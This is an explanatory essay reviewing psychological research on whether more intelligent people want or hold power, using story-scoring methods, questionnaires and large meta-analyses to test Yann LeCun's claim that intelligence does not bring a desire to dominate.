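# Intelligence and the desire for power: what research on people shows, and what it can say about AI

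## What do "intelligence", "wanting power" and "leadership" mean in this research?

Psychologists who study personality and leadership ask whether more intelligent people want power more, whether they get it more often, and whether they do well once they have it. They use tests, questionnaires, group exercises and employment records. The subject matters outside psychology because of an argument about artificial intelligence. If great intelligence by itself made a machine want to rule, we would expect to see some of the same tendency in people, and some writers on AI say there is none.

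Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on the neural networks behind current AI, has made this argument for years. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people who seek positions of power "are rarely the smartest among us". In January 2024 he told TIME that "the smartest among us do not want to dominate the others", and gave the example of international politics, where he said the smartest are not the chiefs. The interviewer answered that the people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that LeCun was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

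Whether intelligent people want power and whether they hold office are separate questions, but LeCun moved from the first to the second in the TIME interview as if one settled the other. Suppose very bright people wanted office exactly as much as everyone else, but voters found them cold. Leaders would then be unremarkable in intelligence, and that wouldn't show what bright people want. Or suppose a civil service filled its senior posts by examination. Bright people would run it whether or not they wanted power. We also wouldn't know in either case whether the people in charge ran things well.

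So the claim about the smartest conflates how ability relates to wanting power, to holding power, and to being judged a good leader. Evidence about one of these relations is relevant to another only with a further assumption about how people come to power or how others judge them once they have it.

### General mental ability and the IQ scale

LeCun and Zador use "intelligence" to mean the ability to acquire and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal. Psychologists use a narrower meaning that they can measure with tests. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as number series or pattern puzzles. Psychologists call what these tests measure in common "general mental ability". It typically accounts for somewhat under half of the differences between people's scores on any single test, and the rest comes from narrower skills and chance.

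An IQ score shows how a person did on such tests compared with other people of the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, at 15 (16 on some tests). About two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115, and about 2 in 100 score above 130. The scale has no zero point, so a person with an IQ of 120 is not "20 percent more intelligent" than a person with an IQ of 100.

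The sentence from *Don't Fear the Terminator* can be true even if the smartest people are much keener on power than everyone else. If "the smartest" means people with an IQ above 130, they make up about 2 in every 100 people. They would also make up about 2 in 100 power-seekers if intelligence had nothing to do with seeking power. If they sought power at three times the rate of everyone else, they would still make up only about 6 in 100, so power-seekers would "rarely" be the smartest in either case. We need to know how the desire for power changes as ability rises, and researchers use a correlation to measure that.

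### Correlation, and why researchers correct it

A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two measures rise and fall together across people. Here are invented scores for five people on an IQ test and on a questionnaire about wanting power, which is scored from 0 to 10. Their average IQ is 100 and their average questionnaire score is 5.

| Person | IQ | Distance from average | Wish for power | Distance from average | Product of the distances |
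|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | -20 | 3 | -2 | 40 |
| B | 90 | -10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 110 | 10 | 4 | -1 | -10 |
| E | 120 | 20 | 7 | 2 | 40 |

Each standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance, which is 14.1 for IQ and 1.41 for the wish for power. The products in the last column average 14. Dividing 14 by the two standard deviations multiplied together, which is 20, gives a correlation of 0.70. The correlation would have been 1 if the wish for power had risen by the same amount with each extra IQ point. Person D, who is fairly bright but fairly uninterested in power, lowers it the most.

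Correlations between a trait and what people want or do are usually much smaller than 0.70. If the correlation were 0.30 and both measures followed a bell curve, about 60 in 100 people of above-average ability would also have an above-average wish for power, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. A correlation of that size leaves many exceptions, so a list of brilliant people with no ambition is very weak evidence against it.

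LeCun made two different statistical claims in his remarks to TIME. He first said that the smartest people do not want to dominate, which suggests a negative correlation between intelligence and the desire to dominate, or at least a drop in that desire among the most intelligent. Moments later he said that the desire to dominate "is not correlated with intelligence at all", which means a correlation of zero. Under that second claim, the brightest people would want power as often as anyone else. A correlation near zero is also compatible with a curved relationship, because the correlation coefficient, r, measures only the part that follows a straight line. If the desire to dominate rose with intelligence up to some point and then fell, the rise and the fall could cancel out.

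Researchers often adjust the correlations they observe, for two reasons. The first is that measurements are unreliable. A person who takes the same questionnaire twice will not get exactly the same score, and two colleagues will not give the same manager the same rating. This noise pushes the observed correlation toward zero. Researchers express a measure's reliability as a number from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). To correct for the noise, they divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. An observed correlation of 0.20 between a test with a reliability of 0.80 and a rating with a reliability of 0.50 becomes 0.32.

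The other reason is range restriction. Among C, D and E, the three most able people in the table, the correlation is only 0.33. Three people prove nothing, but we should expect a weaker correlation whenever researchers study a group already selected for the trait in question, such as managers, officers or university students. People in these groups differ less in ability than the whole population does, so the effect of ability is harder to see. The correction estimates what the correlation would have been if the people studied had varied as much as the population does.

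Range restriction also weakens arguments based on people one knows. LeCun asked his interviewer to think of the many "incredibly smart humans" who have no desire to be anyone's boss, and counted himself among them. But a scientist's colleagues are nearly all at the top of the ability range. Without less able people for comparison, we cannot tell whether their lack of interest in power is related to their intelligence.

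The corrections depend on estimates of reliability and of the population's spread, which researchers often borrow from other studies. If the reliability estimate is too low, the corrected figure will be too high. The same data may give a raw figure of 0.20 and a corrected one of 0.32. For a question about the traits themselves, the corrected figure is usually the better guide, provided that the estimates behind it are sound. For an employer who wants to know how well an actual test would pick leaders, correcting for the test's measurement error would overstate how well it works, because the scores the employer uses will contain that error.

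### Being seen as a leader, leading well and holding the job

"Leadership" covers three outcomes in this literature, and they need not go together.

Leadership emergence means that a group comes to see or choose someone as its leader. *Too Insecure to Be a Leader* follows a common definition of it as the influence that a person without formal authority has over the other members of a group. The classic way to study it is the leaderless group discussion, in which researchers give a few people a problem, put nobody in charge and find out afterwards who led. According to *Drivers or Drifters?*, most research on emergence relies on artificial exercises of this kind, which are weak evidence of who rises in a real organisation over years.

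*Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups* (Härtel, Hoch and Back, 2024) used a variant in which 364 people, most of them students, met in 79 small groups on video calls. In each round, the groups imagined a disaster such as crash-landing on the moon. Each member spent five minutes alone ranking 15 items by their importance for survival, and the group then had up to 15 minutes to agree on a list. After each round, the members rated that round's leader on a six-point scale. One of the eight questionnaire items for leadership emergence is "I can well imagine this person as a leader."

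In this design, the researchers appointed the leaders themselves, giving every member one turn. Their scale therefore measures how much an appointed person seems like a leader, which is somewhat different from becoming a leader without being appointed.

Leadership effectiveness is how well a person performs as leader. Härtel and colleagues measured it with eight more ratings, among them "This person is an effective leader." They also used an objective measure, which compared each group's ranking of the survival items with a ranking of the same items by experts. A group's score was the sum of the differences between the two rankings over all 15 items, so a lower score meant a better performance. For example, if a group placed an item third and the experts placed it first, that added two to the group's score.

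Leaders' ratings don't always match their groups' results. A fluent, confident leader may steer a group to a poor result and still be rated highly. When the same people rate emergence and effectiveness in one sitting, a general liking for someone can also raise both scores. So when a study finds that brighter people are "more effective", one has to check whether its method measured colleagues' opinions of them or what their groups achieved.

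Leadership role occupancy means holding a job that involves supervising others. Daly, Egan and O'Reilly (2015), in *Childhood General Cognitive Ability Predicts Leadership Role Occupancy*, measured it with data from two British studies that followed people from childhood, with about 17,000 working participants between them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Leadership Potential be Predicted at Age 10?*, interviewers asked participants roughly every ten years, starting in their twenties, whether they managed anyone at work. Those who did then said whether they supervised more or fewer than 25 people.

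Other researchers use job titles instead of interviews. *Genetics, leadership position, and well-being*, a genetic study of 248,640 people, sorted them into leaders and nonleaders by their codes in the official British classification of occupations. It also scored occupations on "managing demands", a finer measure built from nine ratings of how much each occupation requires people to manage others, resources and tasks.

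Of the three outcomes, role occupancy is the closest to holding power, but most of the roles carry only modest power. A yes-or-no coding treats a night-shift supervisor the same as the head of a large company. The political chiefs LeCun refers to are so few that even a very large sample of workers will include hardly any. Employment records also don't show whether a manager wanted the post or merely accepted it.

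### Wanting power for its own sake and as a means

Psychologists define the power motive as a lasting tendency to want impact on, or control over, other people. They score it from questionnaires or from stories that people write about pictures. In the same literature, dominance is a personality trait, the tendency to assert oneself and take charge of others. The everyday verb "to dominate" can refer to the wish, the behavior or the resulting position, which is one reason arguments about it get confused.

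People can also want power in two different ways. One is as a final goal, which means they want it for its own sake. Suppose a man has chaired the committee of a local tennis club for fifteen years. He has no strong views about the courts or the fees, but he likes that members have to ask him. If someone offered to run the club exactly as he does and spare him the trouble, he would be hurt.

A mother might run for the board of her daughter's school because the road outside is dangerous and nobody will put in a crossing. She finds meetings tedious, but she may fight as hard for a seat as the man at the tennis club would for his. If the council built the crossing, she would gladly stay at home. Her power-seeking is instrumental, meaning she wants power because it helps with some other goal.

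The difference between them is that if each got everything else they wanted without the power, only he would miss it. Most people who seek office are presumably a mixture of the two, and the mixture can change, as when someone takes a post to advance a cause and comes to enjoy the deference.

He wants power in every club he joins, while she wants it only when she has a goal that power would serve, sees that it would, and has no easier way to reach that goal. She could therefore score very low on a general liking for power in the same month that she campaigns hardest. Researchers can't tell these two people apart from an employment record or a list of board members. They might be able to with a questionnaire about whether people enjoy having influence over others, but not with one only about whether they would be willing to take the post, because both would say yes.

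## How is the desire for power measured, and what does it consist of?

Many psychologists measure the desire for power by asking people whether they like having power over others, which is quick and cheap. But the answers reflect how people see themselves, or how they would like to look, and fewer people will admit to wanting control than to wanting friends. More fundamentally, researchers in a tradition that goes back to the Harvard psychologist Henry Murray in the 1930s thought that people have poor insight into what drives them, so they asked people to make up stories instead.

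### Stories about pictures

Researchers now usually measure the desire for power with the Picture Story Exercise. A participant looks at a picture for about ten seconds, such as a ship's captain talking to a passenger or two women working in a laboratory, and then has about five minutes to write a story about it. Most studies use four to eight pictures. Scorers count how often the characters do, want or feel certain things related to power, on the assumption that people who care about power put more of it into their stories.

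Most researchers now use scoring rules by the psychologist David Winter. Under these rules, described in *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?* (Schultheiss, 2013), a scorer marks a power image whenever a character acts forcefully, controls or manipulates others, tries to persuade someone, gives unrequested help or advice, wants to impress people or cares about fame, or arouses a strong, one-sided emotion in someone else. Wishes and plans count as much as actions. The rules also work on political speeches, so researchers have used them to score presidents who never took the test.

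Here are two invented sentences about the ship's captain: "The man in the cap has been captain of this ferry for twenty years. A passenger walks up to him and, though he hasn't asked, tells him about a quicker way round the island." The first sentence scores nothing, because Winter's rules give no points for rank alone. The second scores one power image because the passenger gives unsolicited advice, so the story gets one point in total.

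Researchers add up the points over all the stories. Schultheiss, Yankova and colleagues (2009), in *Are Implicit and Explicit Motive Measures Statistically Independent?*, found that 190 students at the University of Michigan averaged about five power images over eight stories. Students who wrote more words scored higher (a correlation of 0.45), so researchers adjust the scores for length. Any study of intelligence needs this adjustment, because fluent writers could otherwise score higher on the desire for power just by writing more.

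The six categories may look arbitrary, but they come from experiments. Researchers aroused a concern with power in one group of people, left another group alone, and compared the stories that the two groups wrote. Themes that turned up more often in the aroused group went into the scoring rules. Suessenbach (2017), in *A study of distinct behavioural and cognitive correlates*, describes three of these experiments:

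- Joseph Veroff, in 1957, collected stories from students who were waiting to hear whether they had won an election to become student leaders.
- James Uleman, in 1972, paired up 42 members of a student fraternity for two card games and a match-stick game, and secretly told one member of each pair how to win. They wrote their stories just before they played.
- Winter, in 1973, showed students John F. Kennedy's inauguration speech. The comparison group got something duller, which was a businessman explaining some equipment in Suessenbach's account and a travel report in that of Schultheiss and Köllner (2021), in *Implicit motives*.

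The situation each researcher chose shaped his scoring system. Veroff's candidates, who were waiting for votes to be counted, may have feared powerlessness more than they wanted power, and people with little money and education later scored high on his system. Uleman's fraternity members knew they were about to win, and their stories had more forceful themes. Winter combined parts of both systems in his own, then checked that in all three experiments it distinguished stories by people whose desire for power had been aroused from stories by people whose desire had not.

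A strength of the method is that scores rise when researchers arouse the state the scores are supposed to reflect. Few questionnaires have passed a test of that kind. But the experiments aroused a temporary state, and psychologists use the score to measure a lasting trait. A student who writes about power may always care about it, or she may have argued with her landlord that morning.

Retests give some idea of how much the story score reflects a person's lasting power motive rather than the day of the test. Two trained scorers reading the same stories usually agree well, with correlations above 0.75, but people's scores from two separate tests correlate less strongly. Schultheiss and Köllner give typical retest correlations of 0.71 after a day, 0.60 after a week, 0.52 after a month and 0.37 after a year. Instability on this scale would make any link with intelligence look much weaker. If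 the lasting power motive had a true correlation of 0.30 with intelligence, and the reliabilities were 0.37 for the story score and 0.90 for the intelligence test, the correlation in the data would be only about 0.17.

A person's scores on different pictures also agree poorly, which would be a serious fault in most psychological tests. Defenders of the exercise have argued that a motive fades for a while once a person has expressed it, so a story full of power makes the next story less likely to be about power. Schultheiss and Köllner report that tests of this idea gave inconsistent results. They prefer the explanation that people respond to the prospect of power in some situations and not in others. They cite a study in which people's pattern of responses across the pictures stayed moderately stable over two weeks, even though the order of the pictures changed. If they are right, a person's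 total score depends partly on which pictures the researcher chose.

Scoring the stories is also slow. Scorers must first reach about 85 percent agreement with an expert on practice stories, and each participant's set then takes 20 to 30 minutes to score. With two scorers, a study of 100 people needs more than 80 hours of scoring. Samples in this research are often small, which makes the correlations unstable.

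### Asking people directly

The dominance scale of the Personality Research Form is one of the most widely used questionnaires for the power motive. The psychologist Douglas Jackson developed the form in the 1960s from Murray's list of human needs. The scale has 16 true-or-false statements, such as "I feel confident when directing the activities of others" and "I would like to be a judge."

The scale and the stories do not measure the same things. When Schultheiss and colleagues compared the scale's items with Winter's categories, they found five about controlling others and four about holding formal authority, but none about giving unasked-for help or arousing strong emotions. Someone who loves giving advice but has no interest in office could score high on the stories and low on the scale. Some of the items also don't strictly measure desire. A person can feel confident directing others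 and still prefer not to do it. If intelligent people are more confident in charge because they are good at it, an item about that confidence would make them look as if they wanted power more.

Suessenbach thought that a single score for the power motive ran several desires together. Researchers who study social hierarchies had already separated two ways of holding a high rank. People may defer to someone because they are afraid of what that person could do to them, or they may do it willingly because they admire the person's skill and knowledge. Other researchers draw a similar line between power, meaning control over resources that others value, and status, meaning the respect that others give. Suessenbach collected items from existing questionnaires, added new ones, and looked at which of them people tended to answer in the same way. The items fell into three groups:

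| Motive | What the person wants | What went with it in Suessenbach's studies |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | To make others do things against their will | Anger and aggression, keeping more money in a sharing game, giving less to charity |
| Prestige | To have others' admiration and respect for skill and knowledge | Placing more weight on moral concerns |
| Leadership | To direct others and take the initiative in a group | Higher rank at work, giving more to charity |

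The sharing game was the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide money with another. Together, the three motives accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in scores on two established power questionnaires, so those questionnaires seem to have been measuring these motives. Contrary to prediction, an experiment on how much effort people put into tasks related to the three motives found no significant effects.

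The opposite results for charity show why the division is useful. If dominance goes with giving less and leadership with giving more, a scale that mixes the two could show no relation with giving. Similarly, more intelligent people might be less inclined to coerce others and more inclined to take charge of a group, and a general power score could then show no relation with intelligence. LeCun's remark that the smartest people do not want to dominate others is closest to a claim about the first row of the table, so evidence on the leadership motive would neither confirm nor refute it.

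### Why stories and questionnaires disagree

Psychologists call the motive they score from people's stories the implicit power motive, or n Power (n for need), and the one people report in questionnaires the explicit power motive. The amount of power imagery in people's stories hardly predicts what they report about themselves. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, pooled the studies from 1953 to April 2009 that used both kinds of measure. The 20 samples for power included 2,282 people. After correction for unreliable measurement, the average correlation was 0.038, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from -0.055 to 0.131.

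The correlations were slightly higher for the achievement motive (0.139) and the motive for friendly contact (0.116). The intervals overlap, so the power motive may not be a special case. Older studies tended to find larger correlations than recent ones. Köllner and Schultheiss suspect that early researchers, who hoped to replace the laborious stories with questionnaires, left disappointing results unpublished. If so, the true correlations are even lower.

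Random noise cannot account for the weak correlation between story and questionnaire scores. Köllner and Schultheiss found an average correlation of 0.026 before any correction for unreliability. They corrected the story scores only for disagreement between scorers, not for drift over time. Using a reliability of 0.37 for the stories, the one-year retest figure, and 0.75 for the questionnaires raises the average to only about 0.05. The same calculation raises the upper end of the uncorrected interval from 0.098 to about 0.19.

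So either people have two separate motives, or at least one of the methods measures something other than the wish for power. In 1989, David McClelland, who led much of the early research on motives, and his colleagues argued that people have two. They thought implicit motives grow out of early emotional learning and guide what people do spontaneously, while explicit motives belong to a person's self-image and guide deliberate choices. Some of the best evidence concerns achievement. In a 1989 study by Monica Biernat, people whose stories were full of achievement did well on an arithmetic task but were no more likely to volunteer to lead the group, while people who described themselves as achievers were keener to lead but no better at arithmetic. Experiments by Schultheiss and Joachim Brunstein provide related evidence for power. People's implicit power motive affected how they pursued a power-related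 goal after they had vividly imagined pursuing it, but not when an experimenter simply gave them the goal in words.

On the other view, the near-zero correlation comes from comparing unlike tests. In one, people write stories about a boxer or a couple by a river, and in the other they agree or disagree with general statements about themselves. Schultheiss and colleagues tried to remove this difference. Their 190 students first wrote stories about eight pictures. Later in the session they saw the pictures again, imagined being one of the people in each, and answered 14 true-or-false questions about what they would think, feel or do. The researchers wrote these questions to match Winter's categories, for example "I would try to control the other person(s)."

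The correlation for power was 0.18, which is higher than the meta-analytic average but means that the two measures shared only about 3 percent of their variation. A joint test across the power, achievement and affiliation motives was not significant, so the researchers warned that the result for power might be due to chance. They concluded that the two kinds of motive are independent.

Their data also suggest that questionnaires about power correlate weakly with one another. The matched questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.20 with the standard dominance scale, although the same students filled in both on the same day. That is hardly higher than its correlation with the stories. Its correlation with a scale for aggression was 0.23. So we can't attribute all of the gap between questionnaires and stories to a divide between conscious and unconscious motives. Suessenbach's finding that "power"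 covers several desires would explain part of it.

Implicit measures have a similar problem. In 2015 Julia Schüler and colleagues compared the Picture Story Exercise with two newer tests, the Operant Motive Test and the Multi-Motive Grid. Schultheiss and Köllner report that neither newer test agreed with the Picture Story Exercise. They blame the newer tests, which nobody has validated with arousal experiments, and point out that the grid combines pictures with self-report items and behaves much like a questionnaire. Their defence is reasonable, but three tests meant to measure the same implicit motives should agree, and a sceptic could count the disagreement against all three.

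There is a better case for two motives than for pure noise, but it doesn't show that the stories capture "real" wanting and the questionnaires only self-image. In research on intelligence, a result from one method can't be assumed to hold for the other, because intelligence could be related to what people report about themselves but not to the stories they write, or the other way round.

### Testosterone after winning and losing

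Researchers can also test the story measure against hormones, which don't depend on what people report. If the stories pick up a real disposition, people with high scores should react differently from others when they gain or lose dominance. According to an influential theory by the sociologist Allan Mazur, testosterone rises in men who win a contest for status and falls in men who lose one. The evidence for this simple pattern is mixed. *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome* (Oxford, Tiedtke and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which 47 percent of studies found the pattern, 49 percent did not, and 4 percent found the reverse. One proposed explanation is that winning and losing matter more to some people than to others.

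*Effects of Implicit Power Motivation on Men's and Women's Implicit Learning* (Schultheiss, Wirth and colleagues, 2005) tested this in one experiment with 95 men and another with 75 women. Students wrote stories about pictures, then competed in same-sex pairs over ten rounds, pressing keys in response to asterisks on a screen. The researchers rigged the contest so that one student in each pair won eight rounds and the other won two. They measured testosterone in saliva before the contest and three times afterwards.

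Among the men who lost, a stronger implicit power motive went with a larger fall in testosterone (a correlation of -0.38). Among the women who lost, it went with a larger rise (a correlation of 0.53). The results for winners were weak in both sexes.

Oxford and colleagues, with Schultheiss among them, later ran a larger study with 326 people. Participants thought they were competing against live opponents, who were in fact video recordings, and could punish them with blasts of noise. Some competed alone and some in teams of two. For the individual contests, the researchers expected to see the men's pattern again. Instead it came out reversed:

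| Group | Correlation of power motive with testosterone change, Schultheiss and colleagues | Change that a stronger power motive predicted, Oxford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Men who won | 0.21 (weak evidence) | Fall |
| Men who lost | -0.38 | Rise |
| Women who won | 0.08 (no clear relation) | Rise |
| Women who lost | 0.53 | Fall |

The later results for women apply only to the 65 of 161 who were not taking oral contraceptives. The noise and the teams may have changed how people reacted. Even so, an effect that reverses when the setting changes is weak support for claims about the biology of ambition. The earlier experiments also gave reason for caution. The power motive related to testosterone differently in winners and losers, but in each sex this difference was significant at only one of the three measurements after the contest, and that measurement was not the same for men and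 women. The summary of hormone research by Schultheiss and Köllner cites the 2017 study for its findings on women's estradiol, another sex hormone, but still gives the original pattern for men without mentioning the reversal.

One result from the 2005 experiments, about learning, looks more reliable. Unknown to the students, half of the key-pressing sequences followed a fixed pattern. Among winners, those with a stronger power motive later performed the pattern more accurately (r = 0.24), and among losers they performed it less accurately (r = -0.30). This result held in both sexes, and an earlier study of German men using a different task found much the same. Winning apparently rewarded whatever these people had been doing, and losing discouraged it. Yet they did not report enjoying victory or minding defeat more than anyone else. Psychologists define the power motive by the pleasure people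 take in power, so this finding is awkward unless people can find something rewarding without noticing it.

### Do people want power for its own sake?

Schultheiss and Köllner define the implicit power motive as a capacity to enjoy having an impact on others and to find it unpleasant when others have an impact on oneself. The enjoyment makes power a final goal, as it was for the man who chaired the tennis club. But someone who strongly dislikes other people's influence could escape it without gaining power over anyone, as a hermit could by moving farther away from people.

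*A two-factor scale of perceived power* (2025) makes a related distinction between social power, which is control over what happens to others, and personal power, which is control over what happens to oneself. Most positions of power come with both. A newly promoted manager can give orders to ten people, and fewer people can give orders to her. If she worked hard for the promotion, we can't tell which kind of power she wanted.

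Social psychologists have tried to separate wanting power for autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence, from wanting it for influence over others. Across nine studies in Europe, the United States and India, people wanted power more when they experienced it as autonomy, but experiencing it as influence did not predict how much they wanted it. Gaining autonomy also reduced people's desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

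Ena Inesi of London Business School and her colleagues reached a similar view from research on choice. In *Power and Choice*, they proposed that power and choice both serve a need for personal control, so one can replace the other. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*, people who lack power clamour for choice, and those with plenty of choice strive less for power.

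These experiments come close to testing whether people would still miss power if they had everything else they wanted, as the tennis chairman would. The average participant lost much of their desire for power once they had control over their own lives. This suggests that much ordinary desire for power is instrumental, a way of not having a boss. But the average could hide a minority who would still want power for its own sake however much autonomy they had, and those people may be over-represented among people who seek high office.

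A person who seeks power may really want admiration. Winter's rules count a concern with fame as power imagery, and Suessenbach's prestige motive is a desire for respect. A celebrated surgeon may have all the respect she wants without giving orders to anyone outside the operating theatre. Someone who would give up a ministry to protect her reputation wants status, and would seek office only if it were the best way to gain status.

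Researchers in this field know that people seek power for different reasons. *Motives relate to cooperation in social dilemmas*, for instance, treats this as an established finding and singles out people who want power as a means of feeling superior. But asking why people want power doesn't measure how readily they would seek it when it would help with some other goal.

Neither the stories nor the questionnaires measure that readiness. In Schultheiss's sample story for explaining the scoring, a passenger tries to persuade a ship's captain to let him travel free because he misses his wife and children in Europe. This earns a point for power, although he only wants to get home. Scorers record that a character seeks influence, whatever the reason. Questionnaires have much the same gap, since the dominance scale includes the statement "I try to control others rather than permit them to control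 me" but no question about what the control is for. Questionnaires on the motivation to lead measure how willing people are to take on leadership roles, not what they want the roles for.

To measure the readiness itself, a researcher would have to give people a goal they care about, vary how much power would help them reach it, offer some of them an easier way to reach it, and see who sought power. The experiments on autonomy do something like this for a single goal, but they report group averages, not scores for individuals. Individual scores would be useful because this kind of power-seeking could depend on intelligence even if enjoyment of power did not. A person has to notice that power would help, and work out how to get it, before wanting it for that reason.

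## Do more intelligent people want power more?

More intelligent people rate themselves as slightly more dominant than less intelligent people do. On most other questionnaires related to the desire for power, they score about the same as everyone else. The largest body of evidence comes from *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023), which pooled correlations between personality questionnaires and ability tests. Across 159 samples totaling about 419,000 people, the average correlation between dominance and general mental ability was 0.09, or 0.11 after correction for unreliable measurement.

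These tables come from a book, *Of Anchors & Sails*. The two psychologists and their helpers spent more than five years searching journals, military reports, test manuals and unpublished data for it, and found 1,325 usable studies. Nearly two thirds of the correlations came from unpublished sources. Few of the original researchers had set out to compare personality with ability, so most had little reason to hide a disappointing correlation.

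The table gives the results for general mental ability and seven traits related to power. The descriptions paraphrase the glossary in *Personality Construct Definitions* (2023).

| Trait | What high scorers are like | Samples | People | Correlation with ability | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Forceful and self-assured, would rather lead than follow | 159 | 418,630 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
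| Assertiveness | Take the initiative and get others to act | 11 | 2,061 | -0.02 | -0.03 |
| Ambition | Strong-willed, try to do better than others, enjoy competing | 78 | 46,473 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Narcissism | Self-centered, want admiration | 15 | 8,609 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Machiavellianism | Cynical about right and wrong, deceive others for gain | 17 | 3,247 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Grandiosity and intimidation | Feel superior and entitled to special treatment | 8 | 4,245 | -0.08 | -0.11 |
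| Lack of aggression | Don't try to hurt others or get even with them | 37 | 23,318 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All of these correlations are small. By comparison, a liking for exploring ideas correlates at 0.31 with general mental ability (0.40 corrected). Knowing someone's intelligence test score would hardly help us guess whether they like being in charge, though it would help us guess whether they enjoy abstract discussions.

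Suessenbach distinguishes between coercing others and directing a group. Traits close to coercion, such as aggression and Machiavellianism, have about zero correlation with intelligence. Dominance as Stanek and Ones define it includes a preference for leading, and its correlation with intelligence is slightly positive. LeCun's remark that the desire to dominate has no correlation with intelligence is therefore close to these questionnaire results.

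However, people who did better on tests of inductive reasoning, which means working out a rule from examples, were slightly more Machiavellian (0.10, or 0.13 corrected). That average comes from only four samples. Stanek and Ones also looked at a nearly opposite trait, the tendency not to manipulate others, in 132 samples and found that better reasoners were slightly less manipulative (0.06, or 0.08 corrected). The two results conflict, so at least one must be a poor guide to how reasoning ability relates to manipulation.

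The correlations also vary between studies. For ambition, the average correlation with intelligence is 0.05, but Stanek and Ones estimated that 80 percent of the true correlations lie between -0.16 and 0.29, depending on the people and the questionnaire. More intelligent people may therefore be clearly more ambitious in some settings and less ambitious in others, so the average is not a good prediction for any one setting.

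They did not correct for range restriction because most studies lacked the necessary information. They thought direct selection for ability or personality could have affected at most 8 percent of the samples, so the true correlations are probably only a little larger.

### What a dominance score measures

Project Talent, a survey that tested about 5 percent of all American high school students in 1960, provided about 355,000 of the 419,000 people behind the figure for dominance. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023), Stanek and Ones repeated their calculations without it. The correlation between dominance and ability hardly changed, at 0.08 (0.10 corrected) in the other 158 samples. However, the range expected to hold 80 percent of the true correlations was 0.06 to 0.16 with Project Talent and -0.03 to 0.24 without it, so the narrower range mostly reflected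 the weight of that one sample.

The book's figure for dominance appears to include a short leadership scale from Project Talent. The study had ten personality scales, and ten of the traits in the book's tables lose exactly one sample when it is left out. Nine of the scales are easy to match with nine of those traits, such as vigor with activity and tidiness with order, which leaves the leadership scale for dominance. Two of its five items are "People naturally follow my lead" and "I am influential." A popular girl could agree with both without ever having wanted to be followed. About 85 percent of the people behind the figure of 0.09 were therefore reporting how much influence they thought they had, not whether they wanted more. The 0.08 from the other samples is a better guide, though it comes from many scales of uneven quality.

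Those scales also mix confidence with desire. More able people tend to have higher self-esteem, with a corrected correlation of 0.15 even when Project Talent is excluded. If self-esteem had a correlation of 0.50 with dominance, and ability affected dominance only by raising self-esteem, we would expect a correlation between ability and dominance of 0.15 × 0.50, or 0.075. That is three quarters of the corrected figure of 0.10. Some of it could still reflect a real desire for power, if confidence makes people want power.

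The result also depends on the type of ability. Dominance correlates at only 0.05 with fluid ability (solving unfamiliar problems) and 0.03 with inductive reasoning. *Of Anchors & Sails* reports a somewhat stronger link with tests of how quickly people can recall words or ideas. Someone who finds words quickly may find it easy to take charge of a conversation, whether or not she reasons well. The correlations with reasoning, which are the closest to zero, are probably more relevant to an argument about problem-solving machines.

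A narrower measure gives a similar result. In a meta-analysis of 48 samples, Wolf and Ackerman (2005) separated two parts of extraversion: social closeness, the need for intimacy, and social potency, the need to make an impact on others. The second is almost the textbook definition of the power motive. Major (2013) reports in *Cognitive abilities, personality and interests* that social potency had a correlation of 0.04 with intelligence.

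### Do the very brightest want power less?

LeCun could still be right about the smartest people if the desire for power falls only near the top of the ability range, a curve that the near-zero correlation could miss. Earlier searches for such curves mostly found none. Austin, Deary and colleagues looked for them in four large datasets in *Relationships between ability and personality* (2002) and found none for the broad personality traits. But those traits did not include dominance, and Major thought two of the datasets might have been too small to show a slight curve.

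Project Talent is large enough. After removing students who couldn't read the tests or hadn't taken them seriously, Major had about 367,000 left, so the top 1 percent in ability alone contained more than 3,600 students. Major estimated each student's general mental ability from 37 tests, which ranged from vocabulary to mechanical reasoning, and fitted an equation of this form separately for boys and girls in each of four school grades:

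predicted leadership score = a × ability + b × ability²

Here a measures the straight-line trend and b measures the bend. If b is negative, the curve bends downward at both ends and can form an inverted U; if b is positive, it bends upward. The table shows the results for the leadership scale across the four grades.

| Students | Straight-line effect (a) | Bend (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Boys, original scores | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.08 |
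| Girls, original scores | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Boys, adjusted scores | -0.12 to about 0 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Girls, adjusted scores | -0.11 to -0.03 | 0.09 to 0.11 |

The curve bends upward in every group, so there is no inverted U. In the original scores, the students who reported the least leadership were somewhat below average in ability. Above that point, reported leadership rose faster and faster as ability increased. For the scales in general, a more flexible method, which lets the data determine the shape of the curve, gave much the same results as the equation.

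The adjusted scores are meant to remove the effect of flattering self-descriptions. Students who rated themselves highly on one of the ten personality scales tended to do so on all of them, and this tendency correlated 0.28 with ability. Other research suggests that such a tendency mostly reflects how people rate themselves, because it largely disappears when researchers combine several people's ratings of the same person. Major therefore subtracted it from every scale. After the adjustment, the least able of the younger students had the highest leadership scores. Among boys in the final year, the straight-line trend vanished, and both the brightest and the least able scored higher on leadership than those of average ability.

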